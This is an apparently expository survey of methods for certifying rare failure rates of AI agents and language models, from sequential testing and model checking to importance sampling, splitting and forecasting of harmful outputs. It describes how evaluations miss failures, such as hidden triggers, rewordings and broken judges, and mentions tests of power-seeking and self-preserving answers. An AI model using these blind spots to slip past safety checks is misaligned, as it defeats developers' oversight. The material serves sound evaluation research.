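Younes and Simmons used a method that decides whether a failure rate is acceptable without estimating it. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The tester first chooses a rate that is too high, such as 1%, and one that is clearly good, such as 0.1%. The range between them is the indifference region, where the tester accepts either verdict. The tester also chooses alpha, the chance of certifying an agent whose rate is 1% or more, and beta, the chance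 of rejecting one whose rate is 0.1% or less. After m runs with k failures, the tester computes

ratio = [0.001ᵏ × 0.999ᵐ⁻ᵏ] / [0.01ᵏ × 0.99ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

If the ratio is at least (1 − beta)/alpha, the tester certifies the agent. If it is at most beta/(1 − alpha), the tester rejects the agent. Otherwise, the tester starts another run.

The ratio is the same as the balance in the betting method described earlier, but Wald's test adds a point at which the tester gives up. With alpha and beta both at 5%, the two thresholds are 19 and 1/19. An agent with no failures passes after 326 runs, and one that fails twice in its first 185 runs is rejected. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 628 runs and allows two failures. Wald's test tends to last longest when the true failure rate is around 0.4%, because the effects of clean runs and failures on the ratio then roughly cancel out.

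Wald's thresholds are slightly approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives an example from Younes's thesis in which thresholds set for error rates of 20% and 10% guarantee only that the rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%, though the simulated rates were below the nominal ones. A tester who wants a guaranteed 5% limit can wait until the ratio reaches 20, as in the betting method. Younes and Simmons print the two stopping rules the wrong way round, as do Legay and Delahaye, which matters to anyone programming the test from these papers.

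The position of the indifference region matters more. Younes and Simmons centre it on the limit, as PRISM does. If the limit is 1% and the region runs from 0.5% to 1.5%, alpha does not bound the chance of certifying an agent that fails 1.4% of the time. For a certificate, the whole region should lie below the limit, as in the example above.

With language models, the runs take up most of the testing time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one member. Twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours on one machine and 18,445 would take 95 days, although a tester can spread independent runs over many machines.

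### "Never" and "eventually"

Every run is certain to get a verdict only because of the 50-step limit. Suppose the rule is that the agent never deletes a file without approval. One unapproved deletion shows that a run broke the rule, but without a limit, no finite stretch of good behaviour shows that the run will keep it. If the rule is instead that the agent eventually reports what it deleted, a report confirms that the run satisfied it, but until then the run is undecided because the agent could still report later. PRISM therefore cuts runs off, by default after 10,000 steps, and returns an error if any run is still undecided.

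Finite runs can support one kind of unbounded claim, that something eventually happens. If the agent reports its deletions within 50 steps in at least 95% of runs, then it eventually reports them in at least 95%, because more time cannot undo a report. Hérault and colleagues call such requirements monotone. The same inference fails for claims that something never happens, because the chance of a violation within 50 steps is only a lower bound on the chance of one at any time. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad deletion at each step commits one in 0.5% of 50-step runs and in 63% of 10,000-step runs. If the chance per step rises as a run gets longer, short runs understate the long-run risk even more.

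Certifying behaviour beyond the steps tested requires an assumption about the system. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) studies Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the current one. To use its method, the tester must know the smallest probability of any possible transition. Suppose that is 1%, and a run has kept moving among the same few states, visiting each of them 500 times. If one of those states had a transition out of the group, the probability that the run would not have taken it by now is at most about 0.7%. The tester can therefore conclude that the run will probably stay in those states forever, and work out whether it meets the requirement.

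This helps little with a language-model agent. Its state includes everything it has read and written, so it hardly ever returns to the same state, and some of its possible next words have probabilities far too small to be a useful minimum. A bounded claim is usually the strongest that sampling can support, and the developer should set the bound at least as high as the length of the longest run the agent will make in use.

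### When users and other agents choose

All of this assumes that a run has a definite probability of breaking the rule. Suppose the folder agent makes a bad deletion in 0.1% of runs when the user is patient and in 5% when the user keeps telling it to hurry. If nobody knows how often users do each, the failure rate could be anything from 0.1% to 5%. Computer scientists call a choice like the user's nondeterministic, and Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking cannot handle systems that combine such choices with random ones. PRISM will still sample such a system, but it displays a warning and chooses among the options with equal probability. Here, that would give a failure rate of about 2.6%, which depends on those equal probabilities as much as on the agent.

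The tester can fix the probabilities of users' messages, for example by drawing the messages from logs, and name that distribution in the certificate. Or the tester can list several kinds of user and test the agent with each. If the certificate requires a pass with every kind, each test can use the full alpha of 5%. An agent that fails too often with hurried users has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing every test. But the certificate covers only the kinds of user on the list. A user who picks one of two messages at each of 50 steps can produce about 10¹⁵ different sequences, not counting users who react to what the agent does.

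*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route with simulated robots controlled by policies, which are learned rules for choosing actions. A buyer who gets a policy from a vendor may not know how noisy the robot's sensors and motors will be, so each policy is tested separately at several noise levels, with 10,000 complete episodes at each. An episode fails if the robot does not finish its task or exceeds a safety budget. A policy passes at a noise level if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is at most 5%.

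Counting both kinds of failure makes a large difference. One policy for a four-legged robot failed at its task in only 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%. Without noise, just two of the 12 combinations of policy and robot passed. Another narrowly missed passing, with 4.6% of episodes failing and an upper bound of 5.1%. Because GS and colleagues certify whichever noise levels pass, they must apply the Bonferroni correction across the levels. Without it, the upper bound would have been about 4.9% and the combination would have passed.

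One of the two successful policies, which steers a simple robot to a goal, still passed with 10% noise in its motors, but it failed in 68% of episodes when its sensors were equally noisy. These certificates depend on the simulator, and GS and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real deployment. They also bound each policy's average reward, with the same inequality as the 18,445-run formula. For one policy with a measured average of 26, they could guarantee only that the true average exceeded −274, because the range of possible rewards was so wide.

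### Computing instead of sampling

In probabilistic model checking, the tester writes down every state of the system and the probability of each transition, and a program such as PRISM or Storm computes the exact probability that a run breaks the rule. No runs are sampled, so the result has no alpha, but it is only as accurate as the written model.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked the behaviour of small language models playing simple games. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes, and slips sideways two times out of three. They asked each language model for its move on every square it could reach, and the model checker Storm computed its probability of falling in. This was 96–98% for four of the five models, compared with 18% for a conventionally trained policy. For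 the fifth, Mistral 7B, it was exactly zero, because the model always chose "up" and slid back and forth along the edge. It could reach only four squares, which must be the top row given where the holes are, so it never reached the goal either.

The method requires a written model of the environment and a player that remembers nothing and always makes the same move in the same state. Even under these conditions, the method exceeded its five-hour time limit on one model playing a simple stock-market game. An agent that works with real files and users meets none of these conditions.

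### Trees of possible outputs

Other researchers apply model checking to the text a language model generates. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree with a known probability on each branch. Building this tree requires access to the token probabilities as well as the outputs, but not to the weights. The full tree is far too large to check, so Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step. They add tokens until the total probability reaches a set threshold or the number of tokens reaches a maximum, and group the rest into a single "other" state.

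They checked trees 2 to 10 tokens deep for gender bias, copied text, sentiment and readability. For example, they gave Mistral 7B the words "The player won because" and computed a 3.7% probability that its next five tokens would lean towards men, against 0.3% for women. That tree had about 255,000 states, even though it kept only 80% of the probability at each step. Over five steps, the tree may therefore cover as little as 33% of the total probability, or less where the limit on the number of tokens applied before 80% was reached. The computed probabilities are exact for the tree but only lower bounds for the model.

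Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used the same kind of tree to measure how likely harmful continuations are when a model's most likely response is a refusal. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests, and every model refused all of them when it always picked the most likely token. They then followed the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps and had another language model judge the resulting fragments. Harmful continuations made up 0.2% of the probability for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral 7B. The comparison is useful, but eight tokens is about half a sentence, so a model may still refuse after starting to comply, or give a harmful answer after a harmless opening.

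To turn such a tree into a certificate, the tester has to account for the discarded branches. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, add up their probability and assume the worst about them:

probability in tree ≤ true probability ≤ probability in tree + probability discarded.

Their main example is a tiny model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture parts. The best-trained version matched the correct plan on every test part, and the tree contained no plan with its steps in the wrong order. But the tree left out 2.6% of the probability on average, so the certificate shows only that wrongly ordered plans have an average probability of at most 2.6%. Spieker and colleagues point out that a violation in the tree proves that the model can produce one, but finding none does not prove that it cannot.

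Their second model writes chemical formulas from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its trees, limited to 20 tokens, had 13,150 states on average and took eight minutes each to build. A chatbot's vocabulary is many times larger and its answers run to hundreds of tokens. Each tree, like BEAVER's calculations, covers only one prompt.

*ProbGuard* (2025) analyses whole agents by reducing each step of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has approved and whether a file is gone. It samples many runs and counts how often each combination of facts follows another, stopping when there are enough runs to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the resulting Markov chain is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. A model checker can then use the chain to compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

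The chain treats all moments with the same facts as alike. Suppose the folder agent waits for approval but deletes the files anyway once the user has ignored three requests. If the facts do not include the number of ignored requests, the chain groups safe moments with dangerous ones, and its result may be wrong however many runs the tester collects. Counting complete runs that break the rule avoids this problem, because that method works whatever the agent's next action depends on.

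## Failures too rare to sample

If an assistant fails once in a million uses, it will fail about 1,000 times in a billion, which is far too often when a single failure could be catastrophic. To have a 95% chance of getting through a billion uses with no failure, its failure rate must be below about 5 in 100 billion. By the zero-failure bound, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 58 billion tests without a failure. At any scale, these two 95% requirements call for about 58 failure-free tests for every future use.

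### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, because some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets such a requirement. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

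They also considered shortcuts, such as fitting a trend to a program's falling failure rate as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolating. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to find and fix 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours. Exposing the last of these bugs would take about 22 billion test inputs. Even for a slow system that handles one input a minute, running those tests at 1,000 times that speed would take 42 years.

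Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the whole system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in any given hour could be as high as about 1%. Testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently, because joint failures of two versions are too rare to measure.

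If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and the filter behind it misses one dangerous answer in 100, the combined failure rate is one in a million only when that miss rate holds for the dangerous answers this assistant really produces. The filter may miss more of them, because a request strange enough to make the assistant fail may well make the filter fail too. Measuring the miss rate requires a sample of those answers, which is hard to collect.

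Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering every kind of evidence then available, including testing, bug-fixing trends, redundancy and good engineering practice. Even combined, this evidence often supported dependability claims several orders of magnitude weaker than real applications required. Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set one and explain that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for.

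They add that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible by 2011, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the judge work properly. The same is true for language models, because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel, and certifying a failure rate below one in a million may therefore be affordable. At that scale, a judge that never detects one kind of harm is a bigger threat to the certificate than bad luck in the sampling.

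### What the tester must already believe

Any claim stronger than the tests alone can support has to rest partly on what the tester believed beforehand. Bayesian statisticians express such beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates. Few people can honestly specify a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the tester instead states only a few beliefs they can defend, and reports the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives.

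Suppose a tester believes with probability b that the assistant never fails on the named distribution, and has no opinion about how often it fails if it does. After k clean tests, the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates p, of

[b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ᵏ].

If b is 50% and there are as many future uses as tests, this minimum is 83%, whether the tester ran a thousand tests or a billion. If the uses outnumber the tests by 1,000 to 1, the minimum drops to 50.2%, so the tests have barely raised it above the tester's initial belief. A single failure in testing would reduce the minimum to zero, because it would prove that the assistant can fail, and the tester has said nothing about how often it would do so.

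A 50% belief that the failure rate is exactly zero is also hard to defend for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because such a model gives some probability to almost any string. The tester could instead claim that the rate is probably below one in a trillion. That would lead to nearly the same numbers, but the tester would still need a reason to believe it.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that an apparently neutral prior can greatly reduce the number of tests required. They ask how many failure-free tests justify 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will also be failure-free. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one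 in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the answer is 46,861. The remaining detail of the uniform prior, which few testers could justify, therefore reduced the requirement by about 42,000 tests. They acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability even the conservative method needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

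If a tester doubts that the tests are independent, more clean results can eventually lower the probability that the assistant is good. Suppose a tester initially gives a 50% chance that an assistant is good, failing once in 100,000 requests, and a 45% chance that it is bad, failing once in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the chance that the assistant is bad and the judge is broken and passes everything. After 5,000 clean tests, the probability that the assistant is good rises to 90%. After 100,000 it falls to 79%, and after 500,000 it is 6%. A good assistant should have failed about five times by then, so a broken judge is the most likely explanation.

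Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, prove a general version of this result. Their model has a failure rate p and a chance λ that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the one before, so a run of any length is clean with probability 1 − p. They consider an assessor who wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated.

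In the worst case, any doubt that the tests are independent, however small, eventually makes the assessor's confidence fall towards zero. Confidence first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls. This result depends on the assessor giving no probability to the software being perfect, and early results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the problem is much milder if the assessor gives that possibility some probability. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures tend to be followed by successes, make no noticeable difference. A tester who sees an implausibly long run of clean results should look for faults in the test itself, for instance by checking whether the judge catches failures planted among the answers.

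### Using more than pass or fail

Plain sampling records only whether each test failed. Other methods also use the model's word probabilities, its internal activations or some measure of how close it came to failing. This lets them estimate failure rates far below one in the number of tests, but each has to assume something that plain sampling does not. They also produce different kinds of result:

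| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Unbiased estimate | Probability of each sampled input or answer; in practice usually the weights |
| Recombining activations | Estimate that may be biased | Activations and output weights |
| Multilevel splitting | Unbiased estimate under ideal conditions | A score for closeness to failure; activations in the version for language models |
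| Extreme-value extrapolation | Forecast | Repeated answers to each prompt, or word probabilities |
| Tree search for harm | Guaranteed lower bound for one prompt | Word probabilities and activations |

Unbiased estimates are right on average, but any one of them may be far off. The only guarantee in the table is a lower bound on the probability of harm, whereas a safety certificate requires an upper bound.

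### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to its weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × (sum of the weights of all failures).

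Suppose an assistant fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one request in a million. A tester who suspects this can put the phrase into half of 1,000 test requests and draw the other half from ordinary traffic. About 500 requests will fail. The phrase is about 500,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic, so each failure gets a weight of about two in a million, and the estimated failure rate is one in a million. Plain sampling would need millions of requests to estimate the rate as well.

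The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can. The ordinary requests in the example ensure this, but they do not make the estimate reliable. Suppose a second phrase, just as rare, also causes failures, and the tester does not know about it. The true failure rate is then two in a million. In about 1,999 tests out of 2,000, the second phrase never turns up and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining test, it turns up once, with a weight of 2, and the estimate is about 0.2%. The estimates average out to the true rate, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, with no sign in the results that a second phrase was missed.

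To turn the estimate into a certificate, the tester would have to rule out such unknown failures. The 500 ordinary requests can rule out only those with a rate above about 0.6%, the same limit as plain sampling. Importance sampling is therefore very good at measuring failures that the tester knows how to provoke, but it does not help to bound the rate of other failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this kind of estimation to language models. They built a benchmark from three very small models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs were strings of a few dozen tokens, each drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

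They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to estimate the true probabilities. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually miss the target.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of building a proposal. The first uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input token would raise the model's score for the target, and makes the helpful tokens more common at each position. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score for the target. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens, which the first method ignores, matter more in larger models. Both methods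 need the weights, to compute gradients, and an input distribution whose probabilities the tester can calculate exactly, which nobody can do for real users' requests.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. It first shows that models often have a small chance of answering harmfully when they usually answer safely. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 18%.

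With so many samples, the judge has many chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would get at least one false flag. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may still be false alarms.

To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model. They record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference between the two averages to its activations while it writes. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the original would write an answer one time in 10 million and the steered model one time in 1,000, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

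Estimates vary widely when the steered model behaves too differently from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, which also ensures that the blend can produce any answer the original could. Another option is to switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then apply the same settings to all of them.

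The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, the main comparison leaves out every prompt on which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the method went unchecked on the rarest failures, where people most need it. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

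A tiny probability of failure for one wording is also weak evidence about the next. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Asking Phi-4 for ways "to belittle someone based on their gender" raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer to 0.15%. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewrite raised the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. When the researchers took ordinary samples from the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer samples.

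### Recombining internal activations

Importance-sampling methods have to find failures before they can weight them, and sometimes finding them is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate that string's probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function's output as random. This estimate relies on knowledge of how the function works and doesn't require finding an input that produces the string.

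Wu and Hilton tried something similar with a language model's activations. Their method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into a component along a chosen direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, giving n² artificial sets of activations, and calculates the fraction that would produce the target token.

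Suppose one input in 1,000 gives a strong push, one in 1,000 has a favourable remainder, and the target appears only when the two coincide. Among 65,536 inputs, there will be about 66 of each, but probably none with both. Pairing every input's push with every input's remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, and about one in a million of these produces the target.

This answer is right only if the two parts are independent. The method chooses them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If inputs with a strong push were ten times as likely as others to have a favourable remainder, the true probability would be ten times the estimate, and the sample would probably contain too few cases to show it. The method therefore gives neither a guarantee nor an unbiased estimate.

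On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the method did worse than both kinds of importance sampling. It did better than fitting a bell curve to the model's scores, which barely beat guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the method because it does not depend on finding failures. It could also give developers a new way to train a model to misbehave less, whereas training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures the tester found.

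### Multilevel splitting

Reaching a rare failure can be easier in stages. Suppose each test gets a score for how close it came to failing, and L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing scores, with the last one marking failure. The failure rate is then

Pr(score ≥ L₁) × Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × ...

and every factor can be large enough to measure. A failure rate of one in a million might break down into six factors of 0.1.

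To estimate the failure probability, the tester draws 1,000 requests and sets the first score threshold, L₁, so that the top 100 pass. The tester discards the rest, copies each survivor ten times, and makes small random changes to the copies so that they spread out. An acceptance rule rejects any change that takes the score below L₁, and keeps the copies distributed like ordinary requests that score at least L₁. The tester then sets L₂ so that the top 100 copies pass, and repeats the process until the survivors are failures. Each level keeps a tenth of the requests, so if it takes six levels, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

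If the copies at each level behaved like 1,000 independent draws, the six levels together would have a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need around 18 million requests to be as precise. Splitting requires scoring each changed copy, often many times per level, so its advantage is smaller than the ratio of 18 million to 6,000.

The method assumes that the random changes let the copies reach every part of the region above each threshold, and that the score rises on the way to failure. Suppose half of all failures come from requests that look harmless until one particular word is added. Without that word, these requests get low scores and the tester discards them at the first level, so the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. A deliberately hidden trigger would have the same effect.

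Researchers had already used splitting on image classifiers, whose inputs can vary smoothly. There is nothing halfway between two words, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to activations instead. They fit a smooth probability distribution to the last-layer activations that random inputs produce, then use splitting to estimate how often activations from this distribution would make the target token the model's top choice. The score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest other token.

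The result is the probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the extreme regions that matter. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu investigated some severe underestimates and traced them to the fitted distribution rather than to the copies failing to spread out.

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with the same small models and with target probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They scored the estimates with a different error measure, which can handle estimates of exactly zero without any adjustment. Some methods often return zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure has no finite value. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

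In this comparison, the two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but systematically overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and equally well on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

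A method that usually overestimates can still underestimate in a particular case, so doing well in that second ranking does not mean that a method gives the upper bound needed for safety. The errors were also large, with a spread across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (about fourfold to more than a thousandfold), depending on the method and setting. Some of this spread comes from the benchmark itself, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu say that their method does not certify safety and that nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

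### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A company about to launch an assistant may care less about the exact failure rate than about how bad the worst of the many prompts the assistant receives will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, forecasts this from a much smaller set of prompts. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the behaviour in question. This probability may be measurable even for a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer.

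Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts.

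This means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a recipe for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln q has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

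For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without the usual safety training to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used test sets of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

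Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than only the worst ones. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and a 34% rate is far too high for a certificate with an alpha of 5%.

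Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation, using word probabilities, but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword that would indicate harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher in this experiment, and Jones and colleagues excluded substances for which any of 100 prompts already succeeded at least half the time.

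They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer over a whole deployment. This can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one, because small probabilities add up over many prompts. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that tell the model what kind of assistant to be, and forecast how likely it would become to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for individual questions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

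The forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so they can vary considerably between test sets, and Jones and colleagues give no margin of error. The ten prompts may also not be extreme enough for the Gumbel pattern to apply. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but forecasts at that scale would rely entirely on the assumed pattern.

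Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any answer that the judge considers harmful, rather than of a single sentence. They estimated this risk for 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests and used the results to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so most of those in the second group were new wordings of requests that also appeared in the first. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

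### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, whereas a safety certificate would need an upper bound. Their program searches the tree of possible outputs and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. As with the trees described earlier, this total cannot exceed the true probability, so the bound holds with certainty and involves no alpha.

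The program has to find harmful branches among a vast number of others. Like Angell and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues compute the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless answers. The program first explores branches that are fairly probable and have activations similar to those of harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the program finds less harm and the bound is weaker, but it is still valid because the proof doesn't assume that the guidance works.

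The proof requires that once the judge classifies the beginning of an answer as harmful, it also classifies every continuation as harmful. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, and several experiments used one as the judge. An answer about making nitroglycerin counted as harmful if it mentioned nitric, sulfuric or acetic acid. The bound is then valid for answers containing those words, which could include a refusal that mentions nitric acid.

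The program can reveal behaviour that sampling would miss. In one experiment it found an odd token, "IAA", that the model was very unlikely to write, although it was still among the model's ten most likely choices. After writing it, the model gave harmful answers. Developers could use such examples in further training.

In another experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of nitroglycerin for a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a temperature of 0.8, the program proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. At that rate, sending the prompt a billion times would produce about 600 harmful answers or more. This refutes any claim that the model never answers the request, or does so less than once in 10 million attempts. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%, about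 80,000 times the lower bound. In other cases the program's lower bound was far too small to matter, such as 4 in 10³⁴ for Phi-4 at a low temperature, though a tiny lower bound is not evidence of safety.

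## When deployment differs from the test

A failure-rate certificate applies to one distribution of inputs. An assistant that passed a test on last month's requests will have to answer next month's, and some users may search for requests that make it fail. Whether the certificate is still informative depends on how far the inputs can change and who chooses them.

### How far a failure rate can rise

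Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as it was in the test. B is then a bound on the density ratio, p_dep(x)/p_test(x), which compares an input's probability under the deployment distribution with its probability under the test distribution. If f(x) is the chance that the model fails on input x, then

failure rate in use = Σ p_dep(x) f(x) ≤ B × Σ p_test(x) f(x) = B × failure rate in the test.

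The failure rate can therefore grow at most B-fold. If 1,000 tests without a failure certify a rate below 0.3%, and B is 4, then the rate in deployment is below 1.2%, with the same alpha. The rate grows by the full factor of B if all the failures occur on inputs that are B times as common in deployment as in the test.

Without a bound on the density ratio, the failure rate can rise from almost 0 in testing to 1 in deployment. Suppose an assistant fails on every request in Welsh and on no others. If it is tested on 1,000 requests drawn at random from last month's, of which one in a million was in Welsh, it has a 99.9% chance of passing every test. If a Welsh-speaking council then adopts it for its staff, it may fail on every request.

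Developers can rarely estimate B from logs, because almost every long request appears only once. But they may be able to work it out from how they built the test. Suppose the test sampled last month's requests, 2% of which came from a hospital's staff, and the developer now gives the hospital its own copy of the assistant. If the staff keep asking the same sorts of things, no request is more than 50 times as likely at the hospital as in the test. The 0.3% limit then rises to 15%, which is of little use. Testing 1,000 of the hospital's own requests would bring it back to 0.3%.

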